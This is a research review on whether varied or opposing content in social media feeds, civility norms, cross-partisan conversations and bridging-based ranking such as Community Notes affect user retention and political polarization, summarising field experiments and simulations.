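| Zhang and colleagues | 0.097% more categories in which users showed an interest | 0.069% more daily users; main retention measure up 0.029% |
| Dewu | Novelty measures up by 4.6% and 4.9% | Engagement measures up by 0.07% to 0.3% |
| *Optimizing Recall or Relevance?* | 0.25% more distinct items viewed | 0.05% more daily users; 0.22% more time spent |
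| Pinterest | About 1% more clicks on images seen before | About 0.1% more active users |

On a platform with 100 million daily users, a gain of 0.069% is 69,000 people, which a company would value. But none of these tests isolates variety. Kuaishou's new system also changed how well the feed matched people's tastes, and users finished more videos. At Pinterest, bringing back familiar images also increased use, which the boredom theory does not easily explain. Companies also probably publish successful tests more often than failed ones.

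### Variety shown and variety watched

Users decide which of a platform's recommendations they consume. For example, someone shown 100 videos about cooking and science might watch 30% of the cooking videos and 10% of the science ones.

| | Usual feed | More varied feed |
|---|---|---|
| Videos shown | 90 cooking, 10 science | 60 cooking, 40 science |
| Videos watched | 27 cooking, 1 science | 18 cooking, 4 science |
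| Science as a share of videos shown | 10% | 40% |
| Science as a share of videos watched | 4% | 18% |

The varied feed raises science's share of the videos she sees by 30 percentage points, but its share of the videos she watches by only 14. She also watches 22 videos instead of 28, so the change would look like a failure in a short experiment. If she discovers that she likes science and starts watching 30% of the science videos too, she will watch 30 videos in total, more than before. The case for exploration depends on how often users discover new interests this way.

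A more varied feed may not often lead people to choose more varied content. Sun and colleagues found no clear change in the variety of films people rated, even though the site offered them a broader selection. The source of a recommendation can matter too. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang and Ji, 2025), an experiment with 2.1 million users of the Chinese app WeChat, found that friends' shares exposed people to more novel content, but that people engaged more with novel content when an algorithm selected it.

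Simulations also suggest that users' own behaviour has a large influence on how varied their recommendations are. In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues had language models play users who either tried new things or relied on the system's suggestions. In one comparison, this behaviour affected the variety of later recommendations more than switching to a different recommender system did. Adding a little randomness to the recommendations did not help much.

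The variety in what each person consumes is also separate from the differences between people. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) measure the strength of a filter bubble by dividing the variation between users' average tastes by the average variation within each user's consumption. In the podcast experiment, personalisation made listeners about 6% more different from one another and narrowed what each one played. Both changes would strengthen the bubble by this definition. A platform could also weaken the bubble by steering everyone toward the same hits, without making what any individual consumes more varied.

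### Topic variety without viewpoint diversity

Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results might extend to political leaning, but their measure could not detect differences in leaning. They measured the variety of each person's listening with Shannon entropy, the sum of −s ln(s) over Spotify's 13 podcast categories, where s is each category's share of that person's listening. All political podcasts belonged mainly to one category, "News & Politics".

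For someone who plays only conservative political podcasts, that single share is 1 and the entropy is 0. If she replaces half of them with liberal podcasts, the entropy stays at 0 because every podcast is still in the same category. If she replaces half with true crime, the entropy rises to about 0.69. The measure therefore can't show whether she is hearing opposing political views.

A feed can cover more topics while showing less content that the user opposes. Suppose a feed of 100 posts has 40 about politics, ten of them opposing the user's views, and 60 about football. To add variety, the platform might cut politics and football to 20 posts each and add 60 about food, travel and science. If the political mix stays the same, the user now sees five opposing posts instead of ten.

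Experiments on news sites involve content closer to politics. In *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019) report a field experiment with a major outlet in which personalised recommendations reduced the diversity of what people read. Users with more extreme political views engaged more with the algorithm's choices. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), however, reviews a month-long test in which another news recommender increased both clicks and the diversity of articles read. Neither experiment tested whether readers stay longer when they see more opposing views.

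The mechanism may not apply here either. Exploration keeps users if it finds something they like but had never been shown. A committed Democrat has usually seen plenty of Republican arguments and knows that she dislikes them. She might still enjoy a thoughtful conservative columnist, but an engagement-based system could have trouble finding one for her. If it counted her angry comments on other conservatives' posts as a success, exploring would lead it to show her more posts she dislikes.

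### What a political test would need

An experiment on political diversity and retention would have to vary the viewpoint of the recommended content while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Four randomly assigned groups would be enough for a basic version.

| Group | Change to the feed |
|---|---|
| Usual feed | None |
| More like-minded politics | Five extra posts a day from the user's own side |
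| More opposing politics | Five extra posts a day from the other side |
| More topics | Five extra posts a day on unfamiliar, non-political subjects |

The extra posts should replace the same kinds of posts in each changed feed, and the two political groups should get posts that match in subject, tone and popularity. Comparing them would then show the effect of viewpoint, because both see the same amount of politics. The last group would show whether topic variety keeps people on the platform where opposing content is also being tested.

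As with account closures, the groups would have to be very large. If 90% of users normally remain active after three months, and opposing posts lower this to 89.9%, the experiment needs about 1.4 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall to 89.5% would take about 58,000 in each group. The Pinterest test had around 12 million people in each group and ran for two months, so a large platform could run a test of this size.

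The experiment should also last several months, because early results can mislead in either direction. The effects of personalised podcasts faded within weeks, while the loss from hiding videos kept growing. Users might get used to opposing posts, or they might tolerate them for a month and then leave. Experiments that rerank political posts sometimes record time on the platform, but a few weeks of use is a poor measure of retention.

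Researchers would need records of which posts people opened, whether they muted the sources, and whether they came back on any device. Someone who mutes every opposing account in the first week has effectively returned to her old feed, so her continued use is little evidence of whether she would tolerate the new one. Researchers should also report results separately for people with strong and weak political views, because the two groups might react in opposite ways.

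## Which ways of choosing and presenting opposing content work better?

A platform that shows opposing content must choose how much to show, how far it should be from each user's own views, whose posts to use and how to present them. Researchers have studied all four choices, but mostly by looking at whether people read or enjoyed the content. These studies can help designers find opposing content that users will accept, but the main ones did not measure dislike of the other side, so they provide little evidence about whether the content makes users more hostile.

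### How much, and for whom?

The right amount of opposing content depends on the reader. In *Presenting Diverse Political Opinions*, Munson and Resnick (2010) gave people collections of political opinion pieces with different mixes of supporting and challenging items, and asked how satisfied they were. According to a summary by Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, satisfaction was low when the items conflicted with people's views. When most items agreed with their views, some people were more satisfied and others were not. Munson and Resnick called the first group "challenge-averse" and the second "diversity-seeking".

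The same study also tested whether presentation could make mixed lists more acceptable to challenge-averse readers. Highlighting the agreeable items did not raise these readers' satisfaction overall, and putting the agreeable items first seemed to lower it, possibly because someone who reads the list in order finishes with the items she likes least.

A platform could show more opposing content to people who enjoy it, but challenge-averse users would then see the least, even though the remedy is mainly meant to reach them.

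Some people do say they want opposing information. For *Turn and Face the Strange*, McKay, Owyong and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who had changed their minds about something important to them. Ten said, without being prompted about filter bubbles, that they deliberately sought out views other than their own. A left-wing participant regularly read *The Economist* to keep up with its free-market arguments, and another compared how four British newspapers covered the same story.

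People who have changed their minds may be unusually open, so the researchers also asked ten social media users aged 18 to 30 to keep a diary for a week in September 2020. The participants recorded 48 encounters with information they disagreed with. Some laughed and scrolled on, some read the replies or looked up more information, and two unfriended someone. They rarely changed their minds. Some of their reasons for reading were to understand the other side, enjoy the controversy, and prepare counterarguments, so wanting to read opposing content is not always a sign of goodwill.

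The interviews also suggest that the same person can be diversity-seeking on one subject and challenge-averse on another. One woman who followed people she disagreed with said she could not bear the thought of disagreement on some issues. A single setting for all of a user's politics would not allow for this difference.

### How far from the user's own view?

People seem to accept moderately opposing content more easily than strongly opposing content. In Levy's experiment, liberals who could subscribe to conservative outlets mostly preferred *The Wall Street Journal* to Fox News. In models where posts far from readers' views push them further away, moderately opposing posts still draw them closer. But a system that selects only content users will accept may end up recommending content from their own side.

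Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2017), in *Factors in Recommending Contrarian Content on Social Media*, tried to balance the two aims. They used tweets about the American election posted from 9 to 12 November 2016 to place 6,764 users on a scale from −1 to 1, based on how closely the retweet network connected them to prominent accounts on each side. They scored each article by averaging the scores of the users who shared it.

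They estimated the chance that a user would accept an article with a simple fraction:

acceptance probability = times similar users retweeted similar articles ÷ times they saw them

"Similar" here refers only to political scores. Suppose strongly left-leaning users retweeted 10% of the liberal articles they saw, 2% of the moderately conservative ones and 0.2% of the strongly conservative ones. This ranking would put moderately conservative articles above strongly conservative ones, but liberal articles above both.

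The researchers therefore combined it with four other rankings. Two favoured opposition, one by promoting articles that prominent accounts on the other side had shared and the other by promoting articles that only one side had shared. A third favoured unfamiliar topics, and a fourth favoured popular articles. Each user got two recommendations, one with 60% of the weight on acceptance and one with 60% on the two opposition rankings.

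Of about 6,700 people the researchers contacted, 93 gave valid answers about which article they enjoyed and which they disagreed with.

| | Article chosen mainly for acceptance | Article chosen mainly for opposition | Both the same | Can't say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed | 51 | 19 | 8 | 15 |
| Disagreed with | 22 | 57 | 7 | 7 |

The system could predict which article people would enjoy, but this was usually the one they agreed with more. The ultimate goal was to recommend articles that people enjoyed despite disagreeing with them, and only seven people got one. The answers came from real Twitter users, but only 1.4% of those contacted replied, and the article chosen for acceptance always appeared on the left of the page. The study compared two combinations of features, so it can't show how much the source, the topic and an article's popularity each mattered.

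### Opposing views on each topic

A system that gives each user a single left–right score can also misidentify which content opposes their views. Someone who is conservative on taxes and liberal on immigration might score near the middle, so the system would treat her as a moderate. But a liberal article about taxes and a conservative article about immigration would both oppose her views.

*Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a news recommender that compares users' politics based on the articles they read. Software first extracts the features of each article's text that predict its political leaning. The system combines these features across the articles a user has read, giving more weight to those she probably enjoyed. It then measures how far she is from nine typical readers, each representing a political group from a Pew Research Center survey.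 These nine distances are her "coordinates". To recommend articles, the system finds the eight users whose pattern of distances is most unlike hers, and draws on what they and people similar to them have read.

The researchers tested the new method on 1,000 simulated users and articles covering 14 topics. Each article had a political rating from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative), based on its outlet. For each topic, they measured how far the recommendations were from a user's past reading on this scale. If someone had read only articles rated 1 about taxes and was recommended only articles rated −1, the distance would be 2. The average distance was 1.64 with the new method and 1.00 with a standard method that recommends what similar users read. The simulated click rate was 41% with the new method and 64% with the standard one.

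Choosing opposites badly can fill a feed with extreme content. When the researchers identified opposites by comparing ratings of individual articles instead of political coordinates, conservative users got 107 recommendations about technology, all from the most liberal category. When the researchers used the coordinates, these users got 46 technology recommendations, with an average rating of −0.91.

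The simulation is useful evidence about what the method selects, but not about how people would react. The lower click rate follows from the researchers' assumptions. In one example, a simulated liberal has a 94% chance of reading a very liberal article about abortion and a 10% chance of reading a very conservative one. Real users may differ much less in what they open, as Barrie and colleagues found on their copy of a social media site. Simulated users also cannot become angry, write an insult or mute a source.

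### Letting users set the mix

A platform could let people choose how much disagreement they see instead of guessing what they want. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues tested this in late 2021 with 102 Americans, who each rated 30 political news articles in a session of about an hour. Everyone could vote articles up or down. Half could also see what the system had inferred about their views and interests on 11 topics, and correct it with sliders. For example, a user could move their position on abortion toward the centre and their position on taxes to the right.

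The researchers measured how extreme each person's 200 top-ranked articles were before and after the session. The scale ran from 0, when every article came from a centrist source, to 2, when every article came from a very liberal or very conservative one. The effect of the sliders depended on where people started.

| Extremeness of recommendations at the start | Change with sliders, compared with voting only |
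|---|---|
| Low | +0.28 |
| Medium | −0.31 |
| High | −0.39 |

People given very partisan articles tended to move toward the centre, while people given mild ones moved away from it. The researchers suggest that users look for a "sweet spot" in between. However, each comparison included only about 34 people, and none of the three differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

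Political diversity fell by about the same amount with sliders (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1) as without them (0.16), so the sliders did not lead people to ask for a wider range of views. A feed can become less extreme and less diverse at the same time. For example, replacing an even mix of very liberal and very conservative articles with only centrist ones lowers extremeness from 2 to 0 and also lowers diversity to 0. Many users seem to have wanted milder politics, but not necessarily more opposing views.

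People with sliders also said they enjoyed the system less, even though they had more control over it. The extra work may have annoyed them, or they may have tried articles they ended up disliking.

### Hearing it from one's own side

The same argument may be more persuasive from someone the reader already trusts. Cass Sunstein called such people "surprising validators". In an excerpt from his article in Benton's *Breaking Up the Echo*, he writes that readers might think, "if someone like that disagrees with me, maybe I had better rethink".

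In *Why Does Balanced News Produce Unbalanced Views?*, Glaeser and Sunstein (2013) explain how an article that gives both sides could push readers apart. Readers who trust different people may each believe only the half that fits their existing view. Glaeser and Sunstein argue that this can be rational, because a claim that contradicts what someone has good reason to believe is more likely to be false.

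Suppose Anna, a Democrat, thinks a rent control law has a 60% chance of helping tenants, while Ben, a Republican, puts the chance at 40%. They read a balanced article in which a Democratic economist praises the law and a Republican economist criticises it. Anna believes that Democratic economists are three times as likely to praise a law that works as one that doesn't, but that Republican economists would criticise rent control either way. Ben trusts the Republican economist to the same degree and expects Democrats to praise the law regardless.

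For Anna, only the praise is informative. It changes her odds from 60:40 to 180:40, or an 82% chance that the law would help. For Ben, only the criticism is informative, and his odds change from 40:60 to 40:180, or an 18% chance. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 64, although both read the same article and reasoned consistently from what they believed about the sources.

Now suppose they read only a Democratic economist who criticises the law. If Anna thinks such criticism is three times as likely when a law doesn't work as when it does, her odds that the law works become 60:120, a probability of 33%. Even if Ben learns nothing from it and stays at 40%, they are now only seven points apart.

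Glaeser and Sunstein also propose that the same news can bring back different memories in different people. A story about rent control might remind a tenant of an eviction and a landlord of unpaid rent. Using a trusted source would help less here, because the subject brings back these memories regardless of who is speaking.

The example shows how balanced news could divide people, but not how often it does. Guess and Coppock found that reading one report on each side of the death penalty debate did not detectably push people's opinions further apart, though those were research reports rather than statements by party figures. The theory is about beliefs, so it doesn't predict whether Anna would feel warmer toward Republicans. She might decide that the economist is partly right and still dislike Republicans as much as before.

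Friends may play a similar role. One participant in the diary study by McKay and colleagues said he read a post he disagreed with because two of his friends had shared it and he wondered why. He said he would probably have scrolled past it otherwise.

Surprising validators would be hard for many recommender systems to find. A system that identifies opposing content by its source would classify the Democratic economist's criticism as like-minded content for Anna. To find it, the system would need to recognise the argument as well as the author's politics. Surprising validators are also scarce, because few politicians regularly argue against their own party, and those who do may lose the trust that made them persuasive. Researchers have tried a related option in real feeds, which is to show posts that challenge stereotypes about the other side.

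### Labels, wording and feedback

A platform can also change how it presents opposing content. McKay and colleagues describe an earlier study in which changing the terminology in search results made opposing views more palatable to searchers. This could help when a phrase such as "death tax" or "estate tax" reveals an article's politics before anyone reads it.

Labels can show readers what they are about to choose, or sum up what they have already read. Munson, Lee and Resnick (2013), in *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget*, expected information to influence people most before they chose an article, but they tested a summary of past reading because they thought many people believe in reading both sides and don't realise how one-sided their reading is. The later slider experiment supports this. Participants without sliders agreed that they had seen politically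 diverse articles, but agreed much less after the researchers showed them a chart of what they had been given.

The widget, called Balancer, showed a small figure on a tightrope in the user's browser. If someone visited mostly liberal or mostly conservative news sites that week, the figure leaned as if about to fall. Balancer also suggested neutral and opposing sites to people whose reading was lopsided. A randomly chosen control group saw no feedback for the first 28 days.

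Among roughly 600 people whose reading leaned left, those with the widget shifted slightly further toward the centre than those without it. For a typical person in this group, who made 187 visits to news sites every four weeks, the difference was equivalent to about four more visits to strongly right-leaning sites or 20 more to neutral ones. Most people hardly changed, and a minority changed a lot.

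People whose reading leaned right shifted by 0.99 points on an 11-point scale with the widget and by 0.83 points in the control group, which saw no feedback. The study had only about 40 people in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

These users were unpaid and browsing as they normally would, but they had chosen to install a tool for balancing their reading, so they were probably more willing to change than most people. An earlier version of the widget tracked which news stories people opened from Digg and Reddit, a method that yields little data if people mostly skim headlines. Only six of the 178 people who installed it opened enough stories to complete the experiment.

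Matias, Agapie and colleagues (2014), in *Challenges for Personal Behavior Change Research on Information Diversity*, caution that such tools can improve the measures their designers chose without it being clear what those improvements mean. Balancer counted homepage visits as well as article visits, so a liberal could steady the figure by opening Fox News and closing the tab. Munson and colleagues themselves noted that more balanced reading can sometimes increase polarization, and called for studies of whether tools like theirs reduce it.

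## Do respectful norms change how people respond to disagreement?

A platform can try to change how people treat each other when they disagree, as well as choosing which opposing posts to show. Posting rules brought more newcomers into one large science forum, and some friendly conversations made political opponents warmer toward each other for a while. But neither result comes from a feed, and simple reminders to be civil have done little in political settings.

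### How a norm can work

A social norm is a belief about how other people behave or what they consider acceptable. Posted rules express what the psychologist Robert Cialdini calls an injunctive norm, a belief about what people ought to do, backed by the threat of disapproval or punishment. A descriptive norm is a belief about what most people do.

Rules can show newcomers what a community expects before they write anything. They can also change who speaks, because people who came to insult others may go elsewhere and those put off by insults may join in. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* adds that newcomers who see the rules may feel more confident that they won't be abused for commenting.

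That confidence lowers the expected loss from replying. Suppose a reader would gain 2 points of satisfaction from answering a post but lose 10 if someone insulted her. If she thinks the chance of an insult is 30%, her expected loss is 3 points, more than the gain, so she stays silent. If the rules lower her estimate to 10%, her expected loss falls to 1 point and she replies.

People may overestimate how unpleasant it is to talk with someone they disagree with. In *The Zoom solution*, Binnquist, Dolbier and colleagues (2022) had 122 people talk by video with someone from the other ideological side. The participants' predictions of how the conversation would go were largely inaccurate. The paper suggests that many people avoid such conversations because they expect them to be unpleasant.

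Rules could also put people off. They make commenting more complicated, and newcomers who are unsure whether they fit in may decide that they don't. Rules also compete with the informal norms that audiences create. For example, Lee and Kim found that some insults on YouTube received extra likes.

### Posting the rules in science discussions

Matias (2019), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, tested these possibilities on r/science, a Reddit forum with 13.5 million subscribers. For 29 days in August and September 2016, software randomly chose which discussions had the rules at the top. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions of journal articles and 18,264 comments from first-time commenters.

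Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* gives the wording of the message, which welcomed readers, warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, and added that 1,200 moderators encouraged respectful discussion. The moderators adjusted the forum's display so they could not see which discussions had the message.

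Without the message, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of following the rules. The message raised this by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average.

The higher compliance rate reduces moderators' work, but the extra comments add to it. In a discussion that would have drawn 100 newcomer comments, moderators would have kept about 52 and removed about 48. With 170 comments and the higher compliance rate, they would keep about 103 and remove about 67. The forum gets nearly twice as many acceptable comments from newcomers, but moderators have more work overall.

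Whether rules attract or deter people may depend on the wording or the setting. An earlier analysis by Matias (2016) also included 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, where posting rules cut newcomer comments by about 65%. The message in those sessions was longer, explained how academics could display their credentials, and didn't mention the number of moderators. But Matias had not planned this comparison, and 24 sessions is a very small sample.

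The experiment is direct evidence about one kind of disengagement, staying out of a discussion, and it counts against the fear that rules always discourage people from taking part. It can't show whether individuals behaved better or different people chose to comment. The removed comments included harmless jokes as well as abuse. Most importantly, these newcomers were not facing political opponents, and nobody measured how they felt about the people they disagreed with.

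### Reminders in political discussions

In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) tried a similar idea with politics. In summer 2024, they randomly assigned 520 Americans to six private Reddit groups, which discussed 20 political issues over four weeks. Two groups got reminders to stay civil, respectful and on topic. In two others, participants earned $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment.

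The reminders did not make comments less toxic, spread participation more evenly, or change affective polarization. The payments spread participation somewhat more evenly, though less than one might expect from such a strong incentive.

An effect of the reminders would have been hard to detect in this experiment. Comments in all the groups were already polite, with an average toxicity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most participants were liberals who largely agreed with one another. With only two groups per condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Oswald and colleagues point out that they mainly reminded people of the norm and did not punish anyone for breaking it. On r/science, by contrast, the message warned that moderators would remove comments, and the moderators regularly did.

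The surveys still support the idea that hostility keeps people quiet. Participants who never commented were more likely to see their group as toxic and disrespectful. But among those who did comment, people who saw the group as toxic wrote more. The people who mind hostility least may therefore dominate hostile discussions, although the researchers did not randomly vary how hostile the groups were.

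In another test, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people one of seven messages, or none, as they entered a simulated news feed. The messages included appeals to norms, empathy and reputation. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts, but telling people what others usually do increased engagement with relatively harmless ones. A message alone seems better at encouraging acceptable behaviour than at stopping harmful behaviour.

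### Conversations between opponents

Experiments that pair opponents in conversation come closer to testing how people respond to disagreement. In *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023) built a chat app called DiscussIt. In early 2020, they invited Democrats and Republicans to try the app, and the invitation did not mention politics. The app gave each person a pseudonym and an opponent, and asked the pair to discuss immigration or gun control. To earn the full payment, each participant had to write 14 thoughtful replies within a week. A control group wrote essays on the same prompts.

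Several days after the chats, participants answered what looked like an unrelated survey about health. The analysis included 1,419 people. For those who completed at least ten exchanges, the researchers estimated that chatting reduced polarization by 0.22 SD (margin of error 0.04 to 0.41) on an index that combined opinions with feelings toward the parties. The reduction was 0.19 SD for opinions alone and 0.14 SD for feelings alone, though the result for feelings could easily be due to chance.

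The estimated effect was 0.38 SD for Republicans and 0.09 SD for Democrats, though this difference could be due to chance. Republicans' opinions became more moderate, whereas they had become more conservative in the Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues. Christopher Bail worked on both studies. Combs and colleagues suggest that people find common ground more easily with an ordinary person than with a politician or commentator.

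People who became less polarized tended to have had more polite partners, especially early in the conversation. This fits the idea that respect helps, but the researchers did not assign politeness at random, so open-minded people may have drawn more polite replies.

The main result is also somewhat fragile. According to FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, Lacko and Prošek (2025) reproduced the published numbers, but when they used a different statistical method, an effect looked more likely than no effect for only two of the results.

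### The topic can decide the result

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired supporters of opposing parties in video calls. In their first experiment, 478 people spent about 12 minutes describing their idea of a perfect day. Only a randomly chosen group learned before the call that their partner supported the other party. The experiment therefore measured the effect of knowing that the stranger they were getting along with was an opponent.

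Those who knew rated the other party's voters 9 points warmer afterwards on the 100-point thermometer, an effect of 0.34 SD. Three months later, the difference had disappeared. Even immediately after the call, there was no clear change in related political attitudes, such as willingness to vote against a candidate from one's own party who violates democratic norms.

A second experiment, with 338 people, added two political topics. Some pairs discussed what they liked about their own party, and others what they disliked about the other party. Talking about a perfect day again increased warmth, this time by 0.41 SD. Neither political topic had a clear effect on warmth, and the two combined did significantly worse than the perfect-day topic.

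The two conversations about politics felt different to participants, though neither backfired. People asked to praise their own party felt much less listened to than those in the control group. Those asked to criticise the other party talked the longest, about 18 minutes, and came away thinking dialogue between the parties was more important. Frank criticism may be easier to accept than Santoro and Broockman's overall result suggests, because supporters of a party often share some of the complaints about it.

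These findings conflict less with those of Combs and colleagues than they first appear to. Santoro and Broockman deliberately avoided specific issues, because opponents who discuss one often find that they partly agree. The people using DiscussIt did discuss such issues, and their opinions moderated, but it is unclear whether they liked the other party any better. The medium may matter too, since the results in *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement* favour speech over text.

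The amount of disagreement also mattered in an experiment with British voters, described in *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters, but less so when they disagreed*.

### Help with wording

A platform that wants people to discuss real disagreements could help them phrase what they already want to write. In 2023, the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues tested this in online chats about gun control between people who disagreed. An assistant built on the language model GPT-3 suggested more respectful ways to word a message, and the writer could accept or ignore them.

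The assistant improved the tone and made people rate the conversations more highly, but it didn't change their opinions on gun policy. Because the assistant was assigned to conversations at random, these results are better evidence that respectful wording helps than the correlation with politeness on DiscussIt.

Human facilitators can do similar work, but Nautilus notes that hiring enough of them for all the arguments on social media would be very expensive. Software could reach far more people, if they were willing to use it when angry.

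### Forums built for disagreement

On Reddit's Change My View forum, people post an opinion they are open to reconsidering and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards the commenter a "delta". The forum is an example of how disagreement can work when people ask for it.

In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied exchanges there from 2013 to 2015, covering 10,181 posts and 23,095 users, 91% of whom never earned a delta. They used a language model to label which of Schwartz's 19 basic values each comment supported or opposed, then measured how far apart the poster and the commenter were on those values.

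Commenters were slightly more likely to succeed if the values they usually expressed elsewhere were close to the poster's. Each additional standard deviation of distance between their values was associated with about 8% lower odds of earning a delta. Distance between the values expressed in the opening exchange did not clearly predict success, but over the whole conversation, each additional standard deviation was associated with about 32% lower odds. Successful commenters did not have to depart much from the values they normally expressed.

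Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh suggest that good commenters gradually connect their arguments to what the poster cares about. For example, someone arguing for a carbon tax might start with climate science and then, after learning that the poster worries about family farms, turn to the effects of drought. But the measure also includes posters' later comments. A poster who is being won over may start to express the commenter's values, so agreement on values could be a result of persuasion as well as a cause.

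Self-selection limits how far findings from Change My View apply to feeds. Posters there choose the subject, say that they might be wrong and set aside time to answer, whereas someone who comes across an opposing post in a feed has done none of these things. Commenters also choose which posters to argue with. A delta records a change of opinion, not a change of feeling toward the other side.

Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh propose that feeds could favour opposing posts that appeal to values the user shares, though they did not test this. Users would not have to join a debating forum to see such posts.

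### How long does it last, and for how many people?

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled results from 77 treatments, tested in 25 published studies, that were meant to reduce dislike between American partisans. The treatments ranged from conversations with opponents to corrected misperceptions and calls for civility from party leaders. On average, they improved partisans' feelings toward each other by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale.

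According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three quarters of this effect is gone after a week and nearly all of it after two. An average improvement of 5.4 points would therefore shrink to about 1.4 within a week. The warmth from Santoro and Broockman's video calls had probably faded long before their survey at three months.

The researchers also tested whether more treatment would help. One experiment, with 3,500 people, combined several treatments in one sitting, and a second, with more than 5,000, repeated a treatment over time. Neither produced significantly larger or longer-lasting effects.

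Dartmouth reports that genuine dialogue was the most effective approach but is hard to provide on a large scale. In the first video experiment, 478 of the 7,756 people who completed the initial survey, or about 6%, ended up in a conversation. Some had no interest, but the software also had to find two opponents who were online at the same time. The platform used in the British experiment had earlier drawn about 334,000 visits in the five weeks before the 2021 Dutch election, but visits lasted only three minutes on average and not every visitor got a partner.

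The fading is weaker evidence against norms that are always present, because someone who has one pleasant call returns the next day to the same angry feed, whereas a well-moderated forum affects every visit. Such a norm might keep working for as long as the moderators enforce it. But repeated treatments failed, which is a reason not to assume that small daily effects would add up. None of the experiments on posted rules has tracked feelings toward opponents for months.

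### Can civility rules silence people?

Critics object that civility rules favour people who can stay calm because they have less at stake. Suppose a commenter politely proposes deporting a family, and the family's neighbour replies with a furious insult. Under a rule about tone, moderators would remove the reply and leave the proposal. People whose own lives are under debate have more reason to be angry, so moderators could remove more of their comments even when applying the rule consistently. Moderators may also mistake an unfamiliar dialect or a blunt style for abuse.

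The usual reply is that incivility silences people too. *Citizens Versus the Internet* notes that it can disproportionately affect female politicians and public figures and members of minority groups, so a forum without rules can also burden some people more than others. The r/science experiment supports part of this reply, because more newcomers spoke up when they could see the rules.

There is less evidence on who benefits. Matias counted newcomers without reporting their gender or race, so an overall increase could hide a fall in one group. In the political Reddit groups, people who saw more toxicity were more likely to stay silent, but the researchers found no clear demographic differences between those who stayed silent and those who commented.

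The objection is most convincing against rules that treat anger itself as a violation. A rule can instead forbid insults and threats against people while allowing harsh criticism of policies and parties. In Santoro and Broockman's second experiment, opponents spent a whole conversation criticising each other's parties and were not detectably colder afterwards. Moderators could also check whether they remove more comments from some groups than from others for similar language, and if so, change the rule or how they enforce it.

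## Can a feed favour posts that both sides value?

Besides setting civility rules, which affect how people write, a platform can give more reach to posts that people on both sides approve of. This is called bridging-based ranking. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, which selects notes rather than posts. The largest experiment on feeds with similar aims reduced dislike of the other side, but only very slightly.

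In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) distinguish bridging-based ranking from showing people a wider range of sources. A feed with more Republican posts is more diverse for a Democrat even if she hates all of them. With bridging-based ranking, a Republican's post reaches the top of her feed only if many people in both parties approve of it, and posts by Democrats that Republicans dislike move down. She may see less opposing content than before, but she should find the opposing posts she does see easier to accept.

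*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a simple method that ranks each item by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. That requires knowing who belongs to which group. Community Notes instead infers people's sides from how they vote.

### How Community Notes measures broad appeal

Volunteers on X write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how Twitter chose which notes to show everyone. The core of the method is a prediction of how each person will rate each note:

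predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

Here μ is the general average, i<sub>u</sub> is the rater's leniency, i<sub>n</sub> is the note's broad appeal, f<sub>u</sub> is the rater's side and f<sub>n</sub> is the note's slant. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The last term raises the prediction if the rater and the note lean the same way and lowers it if they lean opposite ways.

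The software starts with no party labels. It adjusts these numbers until its predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, which places people who rate notes similarly on the same side. X then judges the note by its broad appeal, which is the support that the raters' leniency and side do not explain.

The same calculation could rank posts. Suppose 80% of an audience is on one side and 20% on the other.

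| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on the larger side | 90% | 60% |
| Approval on the smaller side | 10% | 60% |
| Raw approval across the audience | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Slant | 0.40 | 0 |
| Broad appeal | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The last two rows are calculated by coding the larger side as +1 and the smaller as −1, with the general average and everyone's leniency set to zero. For post A, appeal plus slant must equal 0.9 and appeal minus slant must equal 0.1, so its appeal is 0.5 and its slant is 0.4. Post B has broader appeal, although post A wins a simple vote.

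In this example, broad appeal is the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates, so the larger side gains no advantage from its size. A fairly partisan post can still score well. If 95% of the larger side and 35% of the smaller side approved of a third post, it would score 0.65 and rank above post B. Ranking posts by the lower of the two approval rates would put post B first.

The real system also penalises large values, five times as heavily for broad appeal as for side and slant. The software therefore attributes support to raters' sides where it can, so a note needs support from raters with varied views to score well. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

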